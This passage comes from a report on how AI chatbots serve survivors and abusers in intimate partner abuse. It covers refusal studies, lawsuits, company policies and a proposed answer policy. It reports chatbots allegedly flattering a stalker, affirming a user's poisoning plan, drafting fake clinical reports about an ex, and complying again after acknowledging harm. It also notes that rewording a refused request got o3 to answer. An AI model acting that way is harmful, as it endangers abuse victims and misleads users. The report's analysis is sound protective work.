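The researchers then sent the 320 scenarios again, with a warning of 60 to 80 words before each one. The warning referred to an EU directive on violence against women, said that text supporting digital abuse would count as harmful, and told the model to consider this before answering. The six systems refused 1,918 of the 1,920 requests. Mistral's model, which had refused none of the scenarios without the warning, refused all 320.

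So every system could recognise the abuse once a warning pointed it out. No abuser would add such a warning, but a company could put one in its instructions to the model. The company would first need to know how many legitimate questions the warning would block, but Lyu and colleagues tested it only on abusive requests. The model might also refuse to help a survivor write down how her husband had justified tracking her.

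In Prakash and colleagues' test, GPT-4o and Claude still helped with some adversarial questions, even though they had been told to put the victim's safety first. The two studies used different models and questions, but the kind of instruction may also matter. Lyu and colleagues told their models to look for harm in the request itself, whereas an instruction to help a victim might even make a model more willing to help an abuser who claims to be one.

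Objecting after a system had answered achieved much less. When the researchers told a system that its justification could enable coercion, it always acknowledged the harm. But when they sent the same requests in new conversations later that day, Claude complied with 52 of the 54 it had complied with before, and ChatGPT with 137 of 142. A week later, they complied with 54 and 140. The failures were therefore consistent. The researchers did not retry the requests that the systems had refused, so an abuser who kept asking might succeed more often than the study suggests.

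The exact rates may not apply to the assistants people use now, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, and consumer apps include company instructions that these tests left out. The tests were also in English and had no long conversations in which an abuser gradually wears down a refusal. Still, a company could run the same pairs on a new model before releasing it. It would need to break the results down by relationship, because an overall refusal rate of 96.6% does not show that most of the remaining failures concern wives and partners.

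Neither study measured how much these answers help an abuser. Lyu and colleagues argue that chatbots spare people the effort of composing their own excuses. That may matter for a man who wants a new argument every day, but Caitlin's partner needed only one sentence and came up with it without AI.

### False reports about an ex-girlfriend

A chatbot probably makes more difference when an abuser wants long documents, or many of them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports that an anonymous woman sued OpenAI in California in April 2026. She alleges that her ex-boyfriend used GPT-4o to create false clinical-style reports portraying her as psychologically defective, abusive and dangerous, and that he sent them to her friends, family, colleagues and clients. According to her complaint, he could not otherwise have produced such authoritative-looking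 documents so quickly or in such numbers.

If a woman's ex-boyfriend sends her client an angry rant about her, the client can tell he is lashing out. A document that reads like a psychologist's assessment is harder to dismiss, and the woman may have to answer it point by point with everyone who received it.

The woman also alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the man's delusions over months of heavy use and that OpenAI ignored three warnings about him, according to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner's delusions*. She says OpenAI deactivated his account after flagging it for activity involving mass-casualty weapons, but staff reviewed and restored it the next day. The account contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion", and his chats named people he was targeting. She says she later reported him herself, and that OpenAI called her report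 "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account.

Police eventually arrested the man, who faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. Bloomberg Government quotes OpenAI as saying it was reviewing the complaint, had suspended the relevant accounts and had improved how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress. The claims about what ChatGPT wrote and what OpenAI knew are the woman's allegations.

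She has asked the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic-style analyses of identifiable people. Such an order would cover the reports she describes, but it might also stop ChatGPT from answering a survivor who asks whether her husband's behaviour suggests a personality disorder. The survivor could get safer advice, though, by asking what to do about the behaviour.

Stalkers have also used AI to make sexual images. James Strahler pleaded guilty in April 2026 to charges that included cyberstalking and publishing digital forgeries. WHIO's *Man accused of cyberstalking, creating AI-generated obscene material learns punishment* (2026) reports that the people he was accused of stalking were exes. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that he received a 15-year sentence for crimes involving both real and AI-generated sexual images.

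### A stalker who called ChatGPT his best friend

Brett Dadig, a podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, stalked women he had met or approached, often at gyms, rather than a partner. His case is useful because prosecutors described what a chatbot had allegedly said to him. He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in March 2026, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). The case involved 11 women from five states. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, posted their names and locations online, and violated protection orders that two of them had obtained. In October a judge sentenced him to nearly four years in prison, according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026).

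Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* quotes the charges against Dadig at length. He called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend". It allegedly encouraged him to continue his podcast because the "haters" it attracted would make him money, suggested that he might meet his future wife at a gym, and told him to keep messaging women.

A web search for places to meet a wife might also have suggested a gym, but it would not have presented his critics as proof of his importance. According to the indictment, Dadig said ChatGPT had told him that the haters were "building a voice in you that can't be ignored". A man who hears this after women have complained about him has less reason to ask whether they are right.

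It is hard to know how much difference the chatbot made. Some of the evidence comes from Dadig's podcast, where he may have repeated only the replies he liked. TribLive reports that his lawyer told the court he was severely mentally ill at the time, with a bipolar disorder diagnosis and three hospital stays in Florida that autumn. Court Watch reports that several Pittsburgh gyms had banned him for harassing women in the summer of 2024, before the events in the guilty plea.

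Prosecutors linked a chatbot's advice more clearly to a man's attempts to meet women than to his stalking of them. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025) says he relied on the chatbot when he tried to meet women at gyms, and that he harassed and threatened them afterwards. FindLaw notes that OpenAI was not a defendant or accused of wrongdoing. He pleaded guilty to stalking the women, but his plea doesn't establish whether he would have stopped without ChatGPT.

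### When the conversation becomes evidence

A man who tells a chatbot what he intends to do creates a record of it. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that OpenAI alerted the FBI in May 2026 to messages from Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old in Florida. Investigators said Zhou had described plans to rape, kidnap and kill his ex-girlfriend over about two months of messages. He mentioned weapons he claimed to have bought and gave details about tracking her schedule and location.

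The ex-girlfriend had kept anonymous messages she had been receiving. Detectives compared them with the chats and found details they said were unique to Zhou. He pleaded guilty in August to aggravated stalking, making written threats and a communications offence. The judge withheld a formal finding of guilt and imposed eight years of probation, two of them with a GPS ankle monitor.

Colton does not describe ChatGPT's replies, so we can't tell whether it helped Zhou or tried to dissuade him. But the case does show that a company can sometimes detect danger that a survivor can't see. The survivor had received the harassing messages but didn't know about the plan. It also mattered that she kept the messages, because they linked the chats to what was happening to her.

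An abuser who knows that a company might report him may be more careful about what he types. He can ask for a summary of his wife's messages without saying what he will do with it, which gives a reviewer much less reason for alarm than a death threat would.

### When the assistant can remember and act

In the cases above, the chatbot allegedly wrote text for the man or encouraged him, and he did everything else himself. An AI agent could take over some of that work. Suppose a woman has blocked her ex-husband's number and email address. To contact her again, he has to find another way to reach her and write a new message each time, and on some days he won't bother. An agent with access to his accounts might do this every day. A protection order would still forbid the contact, but she would have far more messages to read, save and report.

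An agent working on a long task may also take many steps that each look harmless, such as opening a calendar, checking a train time and reading a neighbour's public post. A safety system that checks each step separately could miss that the agent is searching for a woman who has moved away.

Memory could make this better or worse. An agent that has heard a husband's complaints for six months might treat his version of the marriage as fact when he asks whether his wife is lying. But memory would also give it more reason to refuse him. A request to send flowers to an address seems innocent unless the agent remembers him saying in June that she had moved there to get away from him. Lyu and colleagues started every retest in a new conversation, without the earlier correction. A system with memory could carry the correction forward if its designers built it to.

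How much an agent could do would depend largely on which accounts the abuser gave it access to. If a husband manages the family account, an agent acting for him might be able to see the doorbell camera, the phone bill and the children's tablet without breaking into anything. It would be an interface-bound adversary like him, but it could monitor the family around the clock.

Some defences against an abusive partner would also work against his AI agent. An app that requires a woman's approval before anyone sees her location would require it whether her husband or his agent asked. A list of who had viewed her location might become more useful. If the agent checked every five minutes, the list would show 288 views a day, which her husband would struggle to explain as ordinary concern.

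## Why a model cannot easily tell a survivor from an abuser

Suppose someone asks an AI model whether a phone notifies the other person when its owner stops sharing their location. A woman who wants to see a solicitor without her husband knowing might ask this. Her husband might ask it too if he suspects that she has turned off sharing. The model receives the same sentence from both and can't see who typed it.

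Many other questions have the same problem.

| Question | Why a survivor might ask | Why an abuser might ask |
|---|---|---|
| How do I get back into an email account? | Her ex changed her password | He wants to read her email |
| Which apps can hide on a phone? | She thinks there is one on hers | He wants to put one on hers |
| Where are the nearest women's shelters? | She needs somewhere to sleep | She has left, and he is looking for her |

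Small changes in wording can change a model's guess about intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same details about setting off a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the other, which was slightly blunter. An abuser whose first question is refused can try a politer one, or write "my wife" instead of describing a stranger.

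An abuser can also say that he is the victim. This takes a few seconds, and he faces no penalty for lying. Suppose 60% of survivors mention abuse when they ask for help, and only 10% of abusers pretend to be survivors. The claim would then be useful evidence, but if models gave fuller answers to people who made it, more abusers would learn to make it. Once 60% of them did, the claim would no longer help a model tell the two groups apart, and survivors who didn't mention abuse would still get worse answers.

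### When the person asking believes it

Some people who harm a partner may sincerely believe they are the one in danger. James Gates, a North Carolina man, alleged this about his wife when he sued OpenAI in November 2026. Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill* reports that, according to his complaint, she used ChatGPT for work and household questions before asking it about their marriage. Gates says it fed her "increasing mistrust and delusions" that he was spying on her and planned to leave her with nothing. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* adds that, in his account, the delusions included a belief that he was abusive.

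Gates alleges that ChatGPT then helped her plan to kill him. She allegedly presented her questions about a poison as self-protection, saying her husband might give it to her without her noticing. When she asked whether it would show up in an autopsy, ChatGPT allegedly replied that she was asking "for exactly the right reason".

These are claims in a lawsuit. Prosecutors dropped an attempted murder case against Gates's wife in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence, and she faces no criminal charges. OpenAI said that safety was a top priority and that it had banned the user and given information to the police. Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him* notes that the suit concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired.

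If Gates is right, a lie detector might not have helped, because his wife believed much of what she typed. Her messages might also have looked like those of a real survivor. A woman whose husband was poisoning her would want to know the symptoms and whether a doctor could test for the poison. She would have much less need to know the lethal dose or whether the poison would show up after death.

Another suit, over a murder-suicide in Connecticut, involves similar beliefs. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT affirmed a man's belief that his mother was monitoring him and that she and a friend had tried to poison him. OpenAI said it was working with mental health clinicians to improve ChatGPT's responses in sensitive moments, according to WTOP (2025).

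Neither lawsuit shows how often this happens. A model also can't safely doubt everyone who feels watched. Melody's fears, for example, sounded far-fetched until a repair shop found mSpy on her phone.

### How many of the people asking are abusers

The only available estimate of how many questions are asked with abusive intent comes from the Reddit forum r/Stalking. Tabassum and colleagues collected 2,797 questions from survivors there and set aside another 242 questions about technology-facilitated abuse from posts with abusive intent. Those 242 were 8% of the 3,039 total.

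The true share on the forum could be higher or lower. The researchers used an AI classifier that labelled a post abusive only if its author wanted help with stalking, harassing or manipulating someone, or admitted doing it, so an abuser who posed as a victim would have been counted as a victim. But the classifier also made mistakes, disagreeing with human labels on 4% of a test sample. If it wrongly labelled 4% of the victims' questions as abusive, that would account for about 112 of the 242 it labelled abusive.

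A general chatbot may get a larger share of abusive questions about partners than r/Stalking does. A forum with that name probably attracts people who already think someone is stalking them. A husband who sees himself as worried or betrayed might never post there, but he might ask a chatbot about his wife's phone. A chat also feels more private than a public post. A chatbot on a hotline's website, however, may get a smaller share of abusive questions than the forum does.

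The share must also vary by question. Far more abusers probably ask how to hide an app than how to apply for a protection order.

### Why most of the people flagged could be survivors

Suppose a company finds a warning sign in the way people ask for help that flags 80% of abusers but also 10% of survivors. If 1,000 people ask, and 80 are abusers and 920 are survivors, the sign flags 64 abusers and 92 survivors. So 59% of the people it flags are survivors.

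| Abusers among 1,000 askers | Abusers flagged | Survivors flagged | Survivors as a share of those flagged | Abusers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (2%) | 16 | 98 | 86% | 4 |
| 80 (8%) | 64 | 92 | 59% | 16 |
| 300 (30%) | 240 | 70 | 23% | 60 |

The sign is still informative. In the 8% case, a flagged person has a 41% chance of being an abuser, compared with 1.9% for an unflagged person. But a company that refused everyone it flagged would turn away more survivors than abusers.

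An 80% catch rate with 10% false alarms may even be optimistic. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how well 13 models separated safe requests from unsafe ones on standard tests. They used a score called *d′* (d-prime):

d′ = z(share of unsafe requests refused) − z(share of safe requests refused)

Here z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A model that refuses safe and unsafe requests equally often scores zero. The imaginary warning sign scores 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1, which is nearly as high as the models' average of about 2.4. The wording in those tests often shows which requests are harmful. But when a survivor and an abuser send identical sentences, no model can score above zero from the text alone.

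If a company made its model strict enough to catch 95% of abusers, with the same d′, the model would also wrongly flag about 32% of survivors. For every 1,000 people who ask, it would catch 12 more abusers and turn away about 199 more survivors.

Gupta and Tanwisuth gave models eight kinds of written instruction, such as to refuse unsafe requests or to answer directly when possible. The instructions changed how willing the models were to refuse much more than how well the models distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones. More detailed instructions led to more refusals without clearly improving this distinction.

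The three most advanced models in the study answered only 28 to 30 requests each, and a small AI model labelled the responses. A human checker agreed with only 69% of the final labels in a sample. The requests also covered harm in general rather than partner abuse. Still, the finding suggests that the legal warning Lyu and colleagues tested may have made the six systems stricter without making them better at recognising abuse.

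### A threshold for refusing

To decide whether a model should answer, a company has to consider how much the answer would help a survivor and how much it would add to what an abuser could already do. It would have to consider both even if it knew exactly how likely the user was to be an abuser.

Let *p* be the chance that the person asking is an abuser, *B* the benefit of the answer to a survivor, and *H* the harm the abuser might do. Let *u* be the share of that harm that the answer adds. This share is close to zero if he could find the same instructions in a minute with a search engine, and much larger if the model helps him solve a problem he couldn't solve alone.

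The expected benefit of answering is (1 − p)B, and the expected harm is puH. Refusing is better when puH is greater than (1 − p)B. Adding pB to both sides gives p(B + uH) > B, so a model should refuse when:

p > B / (B + uH)

The table compares two kinds of help. The numbers are invented, but *B* and *H* use the same units, so an *H* of 1,000 is a hundred times as bad as a *B* of 10 is good.

| Kind of help | B | H | u | Refuse if p is above |
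|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking who can see one's own location | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 50% |
| Hiding a monitoring app on another adult's phone | 2 | 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.7% |

With the imaginary warning sign, *p* is 41% for a flagged person and 1.9% for anyone else. A model should help both check their own location settings, because both figures are below the 50% threshold for that request, but it should not help either hide an app, because both are above the 0.7% threshold. The warning sign therefore changes neither decision, even though *p* is more than twenty times higher for a flagged person.

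The guess would matter for help between these extremes. If getting back into an account had a *B* of 10 and a *u* of 0.1, the threshold would be about 9%, so the model would help an unflagged person and refuse a flagged one.

Different numbers could change the other results too. If hiding an app had a benefit of 20 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to about 6%, and unflagged people would get the instructions. But a benefit of 20 would mean that hiding an app on someone else's phone was worth twice as much to a survivor as finding out who was tracking her, which seems unlikely.

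Researchers who evaluate AI answers already use ideas close to *u*. Under the scoring rules in *WildSEEK* (2026), an answer fails if it leaves a harmful person measurably closer to their goal. Yuan and colleagues report that OpenAI used to train models to refuse requests that seemed to seek advice for wrongdoing. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead considered whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action".

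OpenAI compared two otherwise similar models, one trained to judge the request and the other to judge its own answer. The second was safer on requests that could have harmless or harmful uses. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for the first model, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. OpenAI was testing its own method, mostly on requests about crime in general, so the results may not apply to partner abuse.

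The person's intent still matters when they state it. Under OpenAI's policy, a model should refuse someone who clearly says they want to cause harm, even if they ask only for general information. The formula gives nearly the same result, because as *p* approaches 100%, it passes the threshold for any answer that adds noticeable harm.

### How clinics, advocates and police decide

Technology clinics usually don't have to judge a stranger from one sentence. Tabassum and colleagues note that people generally reach these clinics by referral from another service. A referring advocate may have met the survivor several times and heard about events that have nothing to do with her phone. At the appointment, a consultant can see which devices she has brought and ask why she can't unlock one of them.

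An abuser could deceive both of them, but that would take much more effort than typing a false sentence. A referral is therefore better evidence than an unsupported claim. But requiring one also excludes survivors who have no advocate, live too far away or can't get an appointment, and these may be the people most likely to ask a chatbot.

When two partners accuse each other, police officers often have to work out who the main aggressor is. They can interview the couple separately, look at injuries and check for earlier calls to the address. Advocates usually hear only one side, but they can ask over several meetings who is afraid of whom and what happens when one partner says no. A chatbot usually has one person's account and no way to check it.

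People make mistakes even with this extra evidence. A woman may scratch her husband's face while he is holding her down. If he is calm when the police arrive and she is shouting, they may arrest her. She could then face a criminal case, and he could use the arrest against her in a custody dispute. Advocates can be deceived too, and Refuge has described abusers who impersonated their targets to try to fool support services.

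It is hard to say how often police and advocates misidentify the abuser, because a study would need to know who the abuser really was, and sometimes only the couple know. News Talk 550 KFYI's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that investigators in the Gates case had a handwritten note, the couple's digital records and items from a search of their home. Prosecutors still concluded that they couldn't prove an overt act.

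People seem to agree on how to read a post when its writer states their purpose openly. Two of Tabassum's colleagues separately labelled 132 forum posts as coming from a victim or showing abusive intent. Their agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this doesn't show they were right, because a convincing lie could have fooled them both.

### What a clarifying question can add

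Before it answers, a model could ask, "Do you want to find out who can see your phone, or where someone else's phone is?" This is a better question than "Are you a victim of abuse?", since an abuser can say yes to that and a survivor may feel that the model doesn't believe her.

This question works because it identifies the kind of help needed without settling who is asking. An abuser can lie in reply to it too, but the lie gets him less. If he says he is worried about his own phone, he receives instructions for checking it, which won't show him where his wife is. A survivor who answers honestly gets the help she wanted.

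Models don't ask such questions as often as they could. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely seek clarification when asked to answer it. They were even less likely to seek it when working from retrieved documents. An assistant that searches the web first may therefore find a page about tracking a phone and summarise it without asking whose phone it is.

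In Gupta and Tanwisuth's tests, models asked for clarification more often when told to prioritise it (47.4% of responses, compared with 32.3% under the other instructions), but they became no better at separating safe requests from unsafe ones. The researchers scored only the models' first responses, though, so the tests don't show what a model could have learned from the user's reply.

Questions also take time, which a survivor may not have if her husband is in the next room. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, propose giving one response that lists each possible meaning with its own answer. A survivor could then find her situation in the list without typing anything else. This works only if every answer is safe to give, because an abuser could skip to one that explains how to track another person secretly.

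### What a long history can add

A long conversation may reveal a purpose that isn't clear from a single message. Someone might first ask how to check their own phone, then how to check their wife's, and finally how to do it without her noticing. The last request would be a reason to refuse even if everything the person had said about the marriage was true.

A long story is much weaker evidence than its length suggests. Suppose each complaint about a partner is 1.2 times as likely to come from a survivor as from an abuser. A model that treated 20 complaints as independent would raise 1.2 to the 20th power and conclude that the full set was about 38 times as likely to come from a survivor as from an abuser. But all 20 come from one person. If he is lying or mistaken about the first, he may well be wrong about the rest, so the true figure could be little more than 1.2.

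The model's own replies make this worse. If a reply in March supports a man's suspicion that his wife is probably hiding something, he may come back in April with more suspicions and cite that reply as support. Gates similarly alleges that ChatGPT was an "echo chamber and amplifier" for his wife's fears. A model reviewing a long history should therefore give little weight to its own earlier replies, unless the user has since brought evidence from somewhere else.

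The chat history may not belong to the person typing. Suppose a woman has spent months telling a chatbot about her husband's violence, and he opens her account on the family tablet. If he asks which shelter would be safest "for me", the model has good reason to treat the question as a survivor's. It might recommend the same shelter it suggested to her the week before.

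## When a model should help, help in part or refuse

An AI model that can't tell who is asking can still consider what its answer would let someone do. Instructions for checking one's own phone reveal almost nothing about anyone else, while a home address can help a stalker find the person who lives there. The large AI companies' rules partly reflect this difference, although the companies wrote them for every kind of misuse rather than partner abuse specifically.

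### The companies' published rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models not to give out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available somewhere online. It also told them to give neutral facts, without detailed steps, on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses. A model could therefore explain that some monitoring apps are disguised with dull names, but not how to install one.

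The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it organises the guidance around five values, including harm minimisation and faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found it similar in practice to the previous version. One change is that, when explaining the purpose of the "root" rules, which neither users nor outside developers can override, OpenAI now puts more emphasis on preventing models from "exposing private personal information".

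Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who uses its Claude models. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which monitors changes to companies' terms. Users may not track a person's location, online activity, communications or associations without consent, compile a dossier on someone in order to harass them, or install a device-monitoring tool without the authorisation of the "system owner".

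Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* applies these rules to agents. People may not use an agent to monitor someone's movements "without notification or consent", or to log in to another person's account with stored credentials without authorisation. The second restriction would cover a husband who tells an agent to open his wife's email with the password saved in the family browser.

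Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, as revised in December 2024, also forbids tracking or monitoring people without their consent. Meta's 2024 rules for its Llama models forbid collecting or inferring private information about people without a legal right to do so.

Some of this wording works badly for couples. A husband who bought his wife's phone could call himself the system owner. Anthropic exempts consumer apps where a user has opted in, and Caitlin opted in to Life360. "Notification or consent" could be read to mean that a husband only has to tell his wife he is tracking her.

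The two companies also seem to differ on information that the user already has. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told models to carry out limited requests to summarise, translate or reformat sensitive material that the user supplied. One example was turning an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. OpenAI reasoned that someone who already has the material gains little from a new version. That is true of a directory, but a husband who has copied 20,000 messages from his wife's phone and has no time to read them would gain much more from a summary. Anthropic's ban on tracking includes "analysis of previously collected data", so it appears to cover searching those messages for evidence of a lover or a lawyer.

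In January 2026 Anthropic also published a constitution for Claude, which includes privacy among the values the model should weigh when deciding whether to help. Because Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, then choose the response that would be best across the whole group. Some requests are dangerous enough to refuse even if only one sender in a thousand would misuse the answer, while others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm. This is the refusal threshold from the previous section in words, and it doesn't settle which questions about partners Claude should refuse.

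Publishing a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 Model Spec that its released models did not yet fully reflect the document. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, describes significant gaps. One example is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic. A sycophantic model might refuse to help a man track his wife but still tell him that his suspicions about her make perfect sense.

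### A proposed policy

The policy below is this report's own proposal. It draws on the evidence in the earlier sections, but nobody has tested it with survivors.

A model should first check whose device, account or location the answer concerns. If it is the asker's own, the model should help fully and include any relevant warning about escalation or evidence. If it belongs to another adult, the model should not help anyone find it, get into it or secretly monitor it. Instead, the model should give *partial help*, meaning the useful parts of what the person asked for that would not enable harm. A child's phone falls in between, because a parent has to protect a young child but the phone also goes to the other parent's home.

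For this test, a phone belongs to the person who carries it, regardless of who pays the bill. Otherwise, a husband who bought his wife's phone would pass the test and she might fail it. Similarly, a message counts as the recipient's even though someone else wrote it. If a man texts a threat to his ex-wife, she can save it and show it to anyone she likes, but she has no such claim to what he texted his brother.

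Some devices and accounts belong to both people, such as a family tablet or a joint account. The model can help either person see who has access, because each needs to know who can see their information, but it should not help one of them watch the other.

A stated wish to harm someone overrides the test. A man might ask how to stop sharing his location so that his ex-girlfriend won't know he is outside her flat. The model should refuse, even though the location is his own. OpenAI's 2025 rules on stated intent also lead to a refusal.

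Under the same rules, a model should never ask about a person's intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking "Whose phone is it?" comes close to this, but the model needs to know this to give any useful answer. The newer version seems to allow such questions more readily. Mowshowitz reports that under it, models should seek clarification where needed or offer safer alternatives.

### Six requests

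| Request | What a survivor may need | What an abuser could gain | Recommended answer | Remaining cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check my phone for spyware | To know who can see her messages and location | A way to search her phone for a disguised safety app | Full help, with a plan before she removes anything | Some people will use the advice on a phone that isn't theirs |
| Stop sharing my location safely | To go somewhere without his knowledge | An idea of how a deliberate gap looks on his map | Full help, beginning with who would notice | He may guess what she has done |
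| Preserve evidence | A record that the police or a court can use | A tidy, one-sided file about her | Full help with what the user received or witnessed, but none with altering it | Some false accusations will look better organised |
| Find where my ex lives | To have court papers delivered, or to avoid him | Her new address | Partial help: no search, but the official routes | She may wait weeks or never find out |
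| Read my partner's messages | Proof of a threat | Her private conversations, including with an advocate | Refuse access, and help with the worry behind the request | Real proof may stay on his phone |
| Monitor my child's phone | To protect the child | A way to follow the other parent, or an app to put on her phone | Partial help: visible controls suited to the child's age | A parent may miss something the child hides |

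A survivor who wants to check her phone for spyware should, if possible, ask the model from a device that the abuser has never used. The answer should cover unfamiliar apps, who knows her passcode and which other devices are logged in to her accounts. A husband holding his wife's phone could ask the same question and claim the phone is his. The model can't prevent this, but it can leave out the names and disguises of apps made for survivors, which a survivor doesn't need because she already knows whether she has installed one.

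If a woman needs two hours to see a solicitor on a working day without revealing where she is, leaving her phone at the office could be safer than turning off location sharing. She would then have no phone in an emergency, so the model should suggest that she borrow one.

A survivor can preserve evidence by taking screenshots that show the sender and date, keeping the original messages, and storing a copy where the abuser can't reach it. Laws on recording conversations vary, so the model should refer her to an advocate or lawyer before she records one. It should refuse to cut one side out of a message thread. She may be embarrassed by her own angry replies, but if a court discovers that she removed them, it may doubt the rest of the thread.

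The model should refuse to help someone read a partner's messages even if he says she agrees. If she does, she can open the phone and show him. The model may still be useful to a jealous man who has done nothing abusive by helping him start a difficult conversation. OpenAI's 2025 rules allow its models to give neutral information about possible legal consequences and suggest alternatives, without shaming the person for asking. This seems wise, because a man who feels accused by a chatbot may take it out on his partner.

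A survivor can have a much better reason to look. She may believe her husband is planning to take the children abroad and that the tickets are in his email. The model can suggest that she ask a lawyer about an urgent court order. In the United States she can also enrol the children in the State Department's passport alert programme, which contacts a parent when someone applies for a passport for their child. The alert won't stop him from taking the children abroad if they already have passports.

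When a user asks to monitor a child's phone, the model should ask the child's age, because a sixteen-year-old has a stronger claim to private messages than a six-year-old. It should recommend only controls that the child can see. If the "child" is really a man's adult partner, she is more likely to notice these controls than hidden ones. The model should also mention that location sharing may reveal the other parent's address and that a court order about contact may limit such sharing.

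### Official routes to an abuser's location

When someone asks where an ex lives, the model can list the likely reasons for needing to know and explain what to do in each case. A survivor can then follow the advice that fits without having to prove anything.

A survivor who wants a protection order against her ex may be able to get one without learning where he lives. The court usually needs to know where to find him, because someone has to deliver the papers to him, but she can often give his workplace or a relative's address instead of his home address, and a sheriff or process server will look for him. If that fails, many American courts allow another method, such as delivery by post or a published notice. If she has moved, she should ask the court to keep her new address confidential before she files anything, because an order that bars him from the area around her home could reveal where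 it is.

If he is in jail, she can register with a custody-notification service. VINE, the best-known American one, calls, texts or emails her when his custody status changes, for example when the jail releases him. She should register a number that he and his family can't check.

For parents, a US court deciding custody or an agency collecting child support can also request a search of the Federal Parent Locator Service, which draws on government and employment records. The result goes to the court or agency rather than directly to the parent. Officials can mark a survivor's record to restrict its release, which matters because the parent searching may be the abuser.

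Most US states also run address confidentiality programmes. These give a survivor a substitute address to put on her driving licence and court papers, and forward her post to her real one. They make it harder for the abuser to find her, though they don't tell her where he is. They can't remove her address from old records, so they work best for someone who has just moved or is about to.

A domestic abuse advocate can explain which of these exist locally and help her apply. The advocate may also be able to ask a prosecutor or probation officer about the conditions of his release.

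An abuser who asks the same question gets the same list. The list helps him much less than an address would, but it can still lead to harm. For example, if the police arrested his wife by mistake, he could register with the notification service and be waiting when the jail released her.

### Survivors whom these routes fail

Many survivors will get little from this advice. A notification service is useless if the police never arrested the abuser. A court may take weeks, and some survivors can't pay a lawyer or get time off work for a hearing. A woman without legal immigration status may fear that going to court will get her deported. In some places the nearest advocate is hours away and has a waiting list.

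A search could greatly help some of these women. One who has already moved twice might want to know whether her ex has rented a flat on her new street, because if he has, she may need to leave that night. A model that refuses to help her does real harm. Her ex may also face fewer obstacles than she does, since he could hire a private investigator, as Mina's abuser did.

The model should still refuse to look up the address, because an address is more useful for finding someone than for avoiding them. A survivor who wants to avoid her ex needs to know where he is at that moment, not just where he lives. But an abuser only needs her home address to find her, and he could repeat the search each time she moved.

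The model can still help her use what she already knows. If she names the places where her ex works, drinks and shops, it can help her plan a route to court that avoids them. It can also draft a short account of the stalking for the police, so she doesn't have to retell it from the beginning to each officer.

### Chatbots made for survivors

Most visitors to a refuge's website are probably survivors, but an abuser can use its chatbot too. In tests by Prakash and colleagues, both Aimee and Ruth answered some adversarial questions. Even if an operator says that all its users are survivors, the model should not help someone search for an ex or access a partner's messages. The operator's statement should lead to changes that survivors need anyway, such as no saved history and a fast route to a human advocate.

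Operators who build on Claude also have to follow Anthropic's requirements for legal advice. Their chatbots may give general legal information without review, but a qualified person must review advice about someone's own case before that person receives it. A woman with a hearing at nine the next morning could get an answer at midnight about how protection orders work, but not about whether her own evidence is strong enough, unless someone qualified was available to review it. The requirement seems sensible given how often these chatbots have made mistakes, but it limits her help most at hours when lawyers are unavailable.

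Anthropic already lets specialists in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards. A similar programme for established domestic abuse organisations could let a clinic's technologists learn exactly how a hidden app works, without making the same details available to everyone. The programme should not extend to finding private people's homes, because an abuser might work for such an organisation or steal the login of someone who does.

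### Agents with tools and memory

An agent could save a survivor hours of work, for example by listing every device logged in to her accounts. It could also do an abuser's work for him, so it should apply the first test to each account it opens, not only to the original request. An agent that starts by organising a man's own photographs should stop if the next step is to open his girlfriend's cloud library.

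Before making a change, the model should also tell the survivor who else might notice it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe principles for agents that the company added in September 2025. An agent should act only within limits that the user has agreed to, prefer steps that the user can reverse, and tell the user about any that can't be reversed. If a woman asks an agent to "tidy up my security settings", it should not remove her husband's tablet from her account until she knows that he may get a notice.

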